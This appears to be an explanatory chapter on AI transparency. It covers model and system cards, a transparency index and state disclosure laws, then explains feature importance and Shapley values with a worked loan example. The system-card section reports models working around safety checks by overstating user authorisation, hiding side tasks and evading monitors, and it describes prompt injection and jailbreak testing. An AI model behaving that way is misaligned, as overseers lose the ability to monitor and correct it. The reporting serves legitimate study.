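AI can do much of the writing. Toma and colleagues built a system called MCGenie that gives a language model another model's files and research papers and has it fill in a card. They tested it on the same 48 models, after removing the existing cards. A jury of AI models judged 26 of the new cards correct and found one to three faulty sections in each of the others. Most errors were mismatches with a cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were unsupported guesses. These figures are rough because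 one juror was the AI model that had written the cards, and the researchers did not check the alleged errors by hand.

Sometimes the sources gave conflicting information. For the speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3, MCGenie copied a technical setting of 80 from the research paper, but the model's settings file had 128. A human writer who trusted the paper could have made the same mistake.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on writing documentation from research papers alone. The best one seldom made things up, but it left out about 21% of the fields that a complete model card should have had, and omissions are harder to notice than errors. Giving it more documents made little difference. The ten models included, on average, less than half of the expected content on abstract topics such as ethics. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating machine-written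 cards as drafts for people to review.

Newer AI models probably do better on both counts, but a system that only summarises documents cannot report the results of a test that nobody ran. MCGenie left the intersectional results empty in 41 of its 48 cards, almost as many as the human writers did. To fill in those results, a system would also have to run the tests, on data that records which groups people belong to.

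### What readers understand

Even a complete and current card is of little use to readers who cannot understand it. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they worked through documentation for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Ten were experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics. The other 20 were analysts without formal training in machine learning, though nearly all used such models in their jobs.

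All ten experts doubted that non-experts would understand a standard card or know what to do with it. The analysts had even more trouble than the researchers expected. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did from the standard card, and one mistook the dataset's name for the model's. Three of those who explained it correctly were unsure. The card was unusually confusing because it combined information about a general language model with information about the version adapted for judging sentences. But the analysts worked with data, so customers and patients would presumably find the card at least as hard to understand.

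Crisan and colleagues also built an interactive card. It opened with a plain summary, explained technical terms, and let readers type in their own sentences, upload data or look at results for groups they defined themselves, much as an explainer dashboard does. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. They had all seen the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the interactive one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Many of the changes they liked, such as clearer language and warnings, would work as well on a printed page.

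One of those warnings appeared when a group was too small for its results to be reliable. It was added because an expert looking at an earlier design thought the model did well for a certain group, then noticed how few cases there were and changed their mind.

Plain design helped less with the sections on ethics and safety. One analyst asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical term for a model that fits its training data too closely, and did not connect it with discrimination. Two objected to more guidance on these subjects because it could make people feel safer than they were.

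Model cards best serve developers and technically skilled buyers. One analyst in the study expected to have six or seven cards open at once and use them to rule models out, which is a sensible approach. For example, a bank's data team can reject a model whose developer tested it only on mortgages, then test the remaining models on its own customers' records.

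## System cards for general-purpose AI models

Model cards work best when the developer knows what the model is for. A credit-scoring model does one job, so a bank can learn most of what it needs to know from a few error rates. A general-purpose language model has many possible uses. The same bank might use one to write refusal letters, summarise payslips and repair the software behind its accounts, and no single error rate covers all of these tasks.

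General-purpose models can also do kinds of harm that a loan formula can't. A model that is good at biology may help a student or somebody trying to make a weapon, so developers test what it could help a malicious user do. Many of these models now work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so developers also test whether they stay within their instructions. The safeguards around a model also affect how much harm it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A system card covers both the model and its safeguards, which is one reason it is long.

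### Inside a 210-page card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out on September 1 and has about 210 pages. The page numbers in its contents list give this breakdown:

| Subject | Pages | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | The model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon |
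| Cyberattacks | 14 | Its overall cyber abilities were the strongest of any model the company had released |
| Harmful requests and bias | 18 | It gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Safety of agents | 13 | It resisted hidden instructions in the material it read better than earlier Claude models, on one outside test |
| Alignment | 49 | It behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 |
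| Model welfare | 27 | In interviews, it rated its own circumstances mildly positively |
| Abilities | 40 | It beat its predecessors on most tests |

The pages on abilities give scores for programming, mathematics, medicine, legal work and much else. For dangerous abilities, Anthropic also has to make a judgement based on the scores. It uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first level can give meaningful help to someone trying to make a known weapon, and a model at the second could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the first level but not the second.

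In one of the misuse tests, on influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic also wrote the test, set the threshold and interpreted the score.

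*Alignment* means, roughly, that a model does what its developers and users intend. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and also monitored its use inside the company. The monitoring found cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million outputs would contain 1,000 such cases.

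The company also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected and at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, the low rate of observed misbehaviour is a little less reassuring.

The safeguards section describes *classifiers*, programs that screen exchanges with the model and block some of them. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cyberattacks, knowing the classifiers would also block some harmless requests. A company that wants to use Fable to check the company's software for weaknesses would need to know this, because the version it can buy may refuse work the model can do.

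The system card covers training data in one paragraph. The company used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. It says its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and does not access password-protected pages. The paragraph does not name any datasets or give amounts, so a publisher could not tell from it whether the model was trained on its books.

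### A shorter card from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after Anthropic's card. It has about 248,000 characters, including appendices OpenAI added later that month, compared with about 392,000 in Anthropic's.

The two companies gave alignment almost the same space. OpenAI devoted 23 pages to it and another 28 to *monitorability*, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

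OpenAI disclosed even less than Anthropic about training data. It said in a single sentence that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, named three kinds of source: public material from the internet, information from other organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers.

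### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

General-purpose models that many products build on are also called *foundation models*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the developers of these models disclose. The index, now in its third edition, has 100 criteria called indicators, each with a definition and an example of a disclosure that would satisfy it. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. One group, for example, requires developers to disclose the top five sources of each kind of training data.

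The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered information on the other six themselves. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The top three companies raised the average considerably, and the other ten averaged about 30.

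The scores of 58 and about 40 are not directly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators for the first time. They added new topics and made several existing indicators harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed the same information as before could lose points.

The set of companies also changed. Four were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so the newcomers account for a large part of the drop. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. This matters because much of the improvement in 2024 had come from information that companies first made public in those reports.

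The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the new criteria, but the averages do not fully support its title. Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing specific information. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time.

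The index also found that companies tended to disclose tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or had been trained on them.

### Does a longer card mean more transparency?

A long card gives specialists more to examine. Both September cards contain results that are awkward for the company, such as Astra's ability to evade monitoring, and a one-page summary might easily have left them out.

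Length is a poor measure of transparency. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that Astra's was the longest of OpenAI's. Yet it contains less information about training data than the company's document from nine months earlier. A shorter card is also not necessarily less transparent. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company's September card was about a third shorter.

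Few people have time to read these documents. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, or two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even regular reviewers skip parts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that much of the material has to be included in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect. Most people will therefore rely on summaries by commentators and journalists. Campsie and colleagues condensed the findings onto trading cards, which have the same problems as short labels.

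Developers choose most of the tests in their system cards, and Anthropic ran the majority of its own in-house. Developers have good reasons to choose their own tests, since older ones may no longer measure the risks that worry them. But a company can also give more space to tests on which its model does well, and outsiders can't see the tests it left out.

Results from different companies are also hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues point out that two companies may report the same benchmark but use different versions, tools or settings. A model that gets more time to reason may score higher without being better. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest scores, because its tests, policies and grading methods change.

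Outsiders often can't confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Companies test several versions during development, some with safeguards and some without. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly these versions can change. SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. It found that one early version, tested with OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

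The test improved the model's own safeguards, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders test models before release. The early result therefore no longer described the updated version. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a reader who saw only the early result could think that the public had nearly got an unprotected model.

System cards can change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly, so anyone who quoted the scores before then used the wrong figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 needed corrections within two days, including to several charts that had the wrong model's name.

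New versions arrive quickly too. Between Astra's release and mid-November, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) as an update on two related models, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a third, and then *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It can therefore take some work to find the document that matches the model in a product.

### Outside evaluators and disclosure laws

In autumn 2026 both companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential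 information and request delays.

People inside a company can examine unreleased models and ask staff how a test worked, which readers of a system card cannot do. Some of their work appears in the cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section with METR's findings in Anthropic's November card.

OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, and six people can't repeat every test in a 200-page document. The public also has to trust that the redactions removed only confidential material. These arrangements don't let customers check which version of a model they are using.

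Laws add duties that a company can't drop when they become inconvenient. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the American state laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit serious risks, and to report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

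The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which both cards describe in little detail. Developers can also sign an EU code of practice to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies. This is weak evidence that the code made them more open, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

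These laws make it harder for a company to stay silent about how it handles serious risks. But they don't prescribe one set of tests with fixed settings, so two companies can both comply and publish results that aren't comparable. Until the Illinois audits begin, the state laws leave much of the checking to regulators and outsiders who happen to get access.

### A classifier with one job

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, along with a card on its performance. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, five outside experts (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explained what they could do with the card's figures. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, led the original model-card proposal.

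The card gives detailed figures for *recall*, the share of abuse images that the classifier catches, and *precision*, the share of flagged images that really show abuse. Lowering the threshold generally catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that these figures help an organisation decide where to set its threshold and when to have people review the results. A charity with many trained reviewers, for instance, might accept more false alarms than a small website could handle.

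OpenAI also gave results by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children could go undetected more often. These results give organisations that use the classifier a reason not to treat an unflagged image as cleared, and they give OpenAI a specific fault to investigate.

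Readers can't tell from the figures whether rival classifiers are better, because the rivals' developers don't publish cards. A lay reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's classifier is the most biased available and prefer a rival whose developer has disclosed nothing. Companies know this, and Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and liability as a major obstacle to disclosure.

The classifier's card was useful to these experts because its error rates bear directly on decisions the tool's users have to make. System cards contain some results of this kind, but a bank that wants a language model to write refusal letters is unlikely to find a test of that task and will have to run its own.

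### What lay readers get wrong

System cards mainly serve specialists, who can look for weaknesses in the tests; regulators, who can compare a company's conduct with its safety framework; and journalists, who can ask why a new model did worse than the last one.

The developer of a model writes its system card and decides whether to release the model. Publishing the card doesn't mean that a regulator has checked the results, though people may mistake a long safety document for a sign of approval. A card may contain serious warnings about a model that is already on sale.

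Percentages near 100 can also mislead. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in a test of *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. This was a large improvement on 96.23%, but if each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. With OpenAI's tests of harmful conversations, readers can instead overestimate the risk. The company chose cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are not representative of ordinary use.

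Readers of a system card can easily mistake "no evidence of risk" for evidence of safety. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to give help that it should refuse. How reassuring the statement is depends on how hard people looked. If, for example, testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

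Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real attacks and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

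## Feature importance for a whole model

Labels and model cards can show how often a model is wrong, but they rarely show what its predictions depend on. For a model with a fixed list of inputs, such as a credit-scoring model, software can measure how much the predictions depend on each input. This measure is called feature importance.

Several different measures are called feature importance, and they can rank the same features differently. One adds up how much a feature improved the model's fit during training. Another shuffles the feature's values and records how much worse the finished model performs. A third trains a new model without the feature and compares its performance with the original's.

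Comparing them on the loan model requires outcomes. Suppose the bank lent to a large trial group regardless of score, then rated each person's repayment on the same scale as the score. Each rating equals the score, 20 + 40H + 30D, plus random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the features. The comparison uses *squared error*, the average of (outcome − prediction)², so a prediction off by 40 points counts as 1,600.

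### Impurity importance

A *decision tree* is a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "High income?", and gives every case in the same final group the same prediction. The training algorithm chooses each question, or *split*, to make the outcomes within the new groups as similar as possible. *Impurity* measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. For numerical outcomes, it is usually the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common choice is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" outcomes. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when all the outcomes are the same.

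*Impurity importance* adds up what the splits on a feature achieved:

importance = sum, over all splits on the feature, of (share of cases at the split) × (impurity before − average impurity after)

Larger groups get more weight in the average. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined many trees grown with some randomness. For such a forest, the software averages each feature's importance over the trees.

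Leaving noise aside, the ratings in the trial group have a variance of 625. A tree that splits first on income removes 400 of this, and its later splits on payment record remove the other 225. These reductions are the importances of the two features, and postcode has an importance of 0.

In a random forest, however, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. Suppose the first split has to be on postcode or payment record. The algorithm picks postcode, which reduces the variance by 256 because postcode usually matches income. Later splits on income reduce it by only the remaining 144. The finished tree makes the same predictions as the formula, and postcode has no effect on any of them. Yet postcode ranks first, ahead of payment record (225) and income (144). An auditor who saw only this ranking would wrongly conclude that the bank scores people by address.

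Impurity importance also favours features with many possible values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using 1,000 simulated datasets of 120 cases each. The outcome was "yes" or "no" with equal probability, unrelated to any of the five features. One feature was a continuous number, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. It also failed to pick out the two-category feature when the researchers made that feature informative, with a 30% chance of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other.

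This happens because features with more values have more chances to look useful by luck. Two categories can be split into two groups in only one way, four categories in 7 ways, and twenty in 524,287 ways. If the loan data contained full postcodes instead of a yes-or-no feature, the algorithm could probably find a grouping that happened to fit past repayments.

scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning package, warns about this bias in its documentation. It adds that impurity importance can reward features that do not help with new cases, if the model has fitted its training data too closely. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a corrected version that removes the bias towards many categories and is almost as fast. The correction is worth using, but the result still depends on how the algorithm built the trees.

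### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* needs only a model's predictions, so it works for any kind of model:

1. Measure the model's error on a set of test cases.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases and leave everything else in place.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled data and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one. Repeat with fresh shuffles and take the average.

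In the loan example, shuffling income gives half the applicants a value that differs from their own. Their predictions move by 40 points, which adds 1,600 to the squared error for each of them, or 800 on average over all applicants. Shuffling payment records moves half the predictions by 30 points and adds 450 on average. Shuffling postcodes adds nothing, because the formula does not use them. Income therefore ranks first, followed by payment record and then postcode.

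The test cases should be new to the model, since a feature may matter on the training data only because the model has memorised noise. Results also vary from one shuffle to the next, and Strobl and colleagues found the most variation in features with many categories. When they weakened the informative feature, so that the chance of a "yes" was 40% in one category and 60% in the other, permutation importance in a standard random forest ranked it first in only 41% of runs. With a different method of choosing splits and drawing samples, it ranked first in 73% of runs. A single ranking from a small dataset is therefore weak evidence, even with a better measure.

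### Refitting without a feature

The remaining method removes a feature from the data, trains a new model on what is left, and subtracts the original model's error from the new model's. Statisticians call this *leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO.

Without income, the best formula for the loan data is 24 + 32P + 30D. Postcode matches income for 90% of applicants and can partly replace it, so the error rises by only 144. Nothing in the data can replace payment record. Without it, the best formula is 35 + 40H, which is off by 15 points for everyone and adds 225 to the error. Removing postcode leaves the error unchanged. Payment record now ranks above income, the reverse of their order under permutation.

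Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. If a software fault scrambled the income column, the existing model's squared error would rise by 800. An auditor examining the model in use needs this permutation figure. If the bank stopped asking about income and trained a new model, the error would rise by 144. The bank needs this refitting figure to decide whether to keep paying for income checks. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that refitting compares two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the feature.

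The sizes of the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly. For payment record, the permutation figure is twice the refitting figure, because shuffled values add error to the old model's predictions, while a new model uses the average instead. Halving the permutation figures gives 400 for income and 225 for payment record, so income still ranks higher and the reversal remains.

In real models, the gap between a feature's importance and the accuracy lost without it can be even larger. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS–WISE photometric classification* (2026) describes a model that classifies astronomical objects. Redshift, a stretching of the light that reaches us, accounted for 80.1% of the total permutation importance. Yet a version of the model without redshift scored 0.9542 on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.9830 for the full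 model. It would therefore be badly wrong to read "80% of the importance" as "80% of the accuracy".

Refitting is slow because a model with 100 features needs 100 extra training runs. The original method also splits the data between training and testing, which leaves fewer cases for each. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) avoids the split, but only for one family of models.

### Reliance, usefulness and effect

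Reliance is a property of one model, while usefulness for prediction is a property of the data. A feature can also be useful on its own and redundant next to others. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, therefore include a measure that compares a model trained on one feature alone with a constant guess at the average. For the loan data it puts postcode above payment record:

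| Question | Income | Payment record | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the loan model's error rise after shuffling? | 800 | 450 | 0 |
| How much worse is a new model without this feature? | 144 | 225 | 0 |
| How much better than a constant guess is a model with only this feature? | 400 | 225 | 256 |

Postcode scores 0 in two rows and 256 in the third, so a bank could truthfully tell a regulator either that postcode is important or that it isn't, using the same data. Rankings based on averaged Shapley values usually show how far each feature moves the predictions, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

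None of these figures shows a feature's effect in the world. Payment record may predict repayment because people with steady jobs tend to have clean records and to repay their loans. In that case, deleting a missed payment from someone's file would raise their score without making them more likely to repay. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a current software package for these measures, cautions that importance does not imply a causal effect.

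Fisher and colleagues worked out when permutation importance has a causal meaning for a yes-or-no feature. The model must capture the true average outcome for every combination of features. Among people who are alike on the other features, some must have the feature and some must not, and which people have it must be effectively random. A well-run medical trial can meet the last two conditions, but a bank's records of incomes and missed payments almost certainly don't.

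### When related features share importance

A different model can make nearly the same predictions while relying on different features. Call the original formula the income model, and compare it with a blended model:

score = 20 + 20H + 20P + 30D

The two models give the same score to the 90% of applicants whose income and postcode agree. For the other 10% they differ by 20 points, which adds 40 to the blended model's squared error. With the same outcomes as before, the permutation importances are:

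| Shuffled feature | Income model | Blended model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 800 | 240 |
| Payment record | 450 | 450 |
| Postcode | 0 | 160 |
| Income and postcode together | 800 | 720 |

In the blended model, payment record becomes the most important feature, although it still counts for 30 points. The model uses both income and postcode, so when one is shuffled, the other still provides much of the same information. Income scores higher than postcode, even though both are worth 20 points, because the repayment ratings depend on income itself.

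The last row comes from shuffling income and postcode together, so that each applicant gets both values from the same other applicant. The pair scores 720, far more than the 400 the two features score separately, and more than payment record. Someone who read only the single-feature rows would underestimate how much the blended model relies on people's wealth.

The astronomical model has the same problem. When the researchers shuffled three measures of an object's size one at a time, the measures had importances of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, or 0.0007 in total. Shuffling all three together gave 0.0021. In the version without redshift, the model's best feature, the joint importance was 0.1422, so that version relied much more on size.

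Shuffling related features together is a good way to handle them, and it takes little computation. But someone has to decide which features to group, and the joint score doesn't show which feature in the group matters most.

### Impossible cases

Shuffling can also combine values that never occur together. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the importance figure then depends partly on what the model predicts for them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. In the loan data, shuffling raises the share of applicants whose income and postcode disagree from 10% to 50%.

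The income model handles these cases well because a high income is worth 40 points in any postcode. More flexible models learn from examples, and they have few or none for these cases. Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data with ten features whose true weights they had set. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were closely related. Random forests and neural networks ranked the related pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Their rankings were correct when the two features were unrelated. Simple additive formulas ranked the features correctly in both conditions.

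A feature can get a high importance score without affecting any real prediction. Ewald and colleagues describe a model that subtracts one feature from an exact copy of it, so its prediction is always zero. Neither feature is related to the outcome, but shuffling one of them stops the two from cancelling out and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. Ewald and colleagues also trained a model on simulated data, and it learned almost the same pattern from two nearly identical features.

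Relationships between features can therefore push permutation importance down, as in the blended model, or up, as in these simulations. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that whether extra importance for related features counts as a bias depends on the purpose. In genetics, a high score for markers close to the one that matters may help researchers find it, but in an audit of a bank, extra importance for related features could support a false accusation.

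*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed *conditional permutation*, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar in other respects. In the loan example, this means exchanging incomes only between people with the same kind of postcode. Most people within each group have the same income value, so only 18% get a different one, and income's importance falls from 800 to 288. Payment record stays at 450 and now ranks first.

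Conditional permutation removes the strange cases, but it also changes what the score measures, which is now how much a feature adds to the others. The figure of 288 is exactly twice the refitting result, consistent with a theorem that Hooker and Mentch proved for additive formulas. A model can therefore depend entirely on a feature that scores near zero. If income and postcode always agreed, income would score 0, although the income model would still give 40 points for it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns about this understatement.

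Conditional permutation is also harder to carry out when there are many features, because few cases match closely enough to exchange values. Analysts can instead predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, but this takes an extra model for each feature, as *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) explains. Borgonovo and colleagues show that even this method can produce values outside the range of the real data. One of their three remedies first converts each value to its position in the feature's distribution, which keeps new values within the observed range. Their proof that the new cases resemble real ones requires an assumption about how the features are related, which an analyst must check.

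Ordinary shuffling is still the natural first step for auditors because it tests the model in use. If related features score high, the auditor can shuffle them as a group and check whether the ranking holds under conditional permutation or after refitting the model.

### Importance across many good models

Analyzing a single model can't show whether a good model has to use a certain feature. Fisher and colleagues therefore study every model of a given type whose error is close to that of a reference model. They call these models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For each model in the set, they divide the error after shuffling the feature's values by the original error, so a ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. They report the lowest and highest ratios.

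If noise in the loan data produces a squared error of 400, the income model's error is 400 and the blended model's is 440, or 10% more. Their ratios for postcode are 1.00 and 1.36. Among formulas that add points for these three features, none with an error of 440 or less relies on postcode more than the blended model does. A bank that used the blended model could not defend it by claiming that accurate scoring requires postcodes, because the income model is more accurate without them.

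Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they trained models to predict its scores for 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among models within about 10% of the reference model's error, shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56. Shuffling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex played between no role and a modest role in the scores.

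This is more informative than a single ranking, but it assumes that at least one of the substitute models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. It also doesn't show whether the scores are fair. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions can partly stand in for race, because arrest rates for some offences differ between groups for reasons other than crime. The ranges are also hard to compute, and Fisher and colleagues described computing them for neural networks as an open problem.

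### Reading a ranking

Feature importance is mainly useful to developers and auditors. A developer can use it to find features that are not worth collecting, and features that need careful measurement because errors in them would harm the model's predictions most. It can also reveal mistakes, since an applicant's file number ranking near the top probably means there is a problem in the data. An auditor who can run a bank's model can use feature importance to test the bank's claim that the model ignores postcode.

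Even a correct ranking is not evidence of cause, though an applicant who sees income at the top may infer that earning more would make them a safer borrower. The ranking also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, as *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) notes. If high incomes lowered both the scores and the repayment ratings by 40 points, income would still have an importance of 800.

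A ranking for the whole model may also be wrong about an individual. Suppose 1% of applicants have recently moved to the country, the bank takes 40 points from their scores, and the repayment ratings follow the same pattern. The permutation importance of this feature is about 32, a fourteenth of the figure for payment record. But a recent arrival who would otherwise have scored 60 is refused because of the deduction. Explaining that refusal requires a local method.

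Because of the same arithmetic, a sensitive feature can rank low and still matter a great deal to a small minority, so dismissing it for its low rank is dangerous. Results can be unequal even when a feature scores zero. In the income model, postcode has no importance, yet applicants from affluent areas are still far more likely to get a loan.

To investigate that gap, an auditor can measure unfairness instead of error. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) proposes scores for how much each feature contributes to a model's bias. In the loan example, shuffling income removes the entire 80-point gap in approval rates between areas, while shuffling postcode or payment record leaves it unchanged. The gap therefore comes from income. But removing income from the data would not close it. If the bank used the retrained formula, 24 + 32P + 30D, and kept its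 threshold at 60, it would lend to half the applicants from affluent areas and to nobody else.

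## How Shapley values divide up one prediction

Shapley values explain the refused applicant's score of 50 by dividing its distance from the average score among the three features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for this division in 1953 as a way to value each player's part in a game.

### Sharing a payoff

Shapley asked how to divide a payoff that several players earn together when they contribute different things. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) used an example in which one player owns a right glove and two others each own a left glove. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worthless. The three players can earn $1 together, but it isn't obvious how they should split it.

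Shapley imagined the players arriving one at a time and credited each with whatever their arrival adds to the group's payoff. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. Three players can arrive in six orders. The right-glove owner completes a pair in four of them and gets 67 cents, while each left-glove owner completes a pair in one and gets 17 cents. The left-glove owners do better under Shapley's rule than in a competitive market, where left gloves would sell for nothing because there is one too many.

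As a formula, the value of player i is

φᵢ = sum, over all groups S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of players.
- S is a group that player i might join, including the empty group, and |S| is its size.
- v(S) is the payoff that group S can earn, and v(S ∪ {i}) is its payoff once i has joined. The difference is what i adds.
- The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

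The right-glove owner's sum is ⅓ × 0 for arriving first, ⅙ × 1 for arriving second after one left-glove owner, ⅙ × 1 for arriving second after the other, and ⅓ × 1 for arriving last. The total is ⅔ of a dollar.

No other rule meets all four of these conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
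- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the same players play two games and pool the payoffs, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

Shapley's original list had three conditions, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, because one of them covered both efficiency and dummies.

### From players to features

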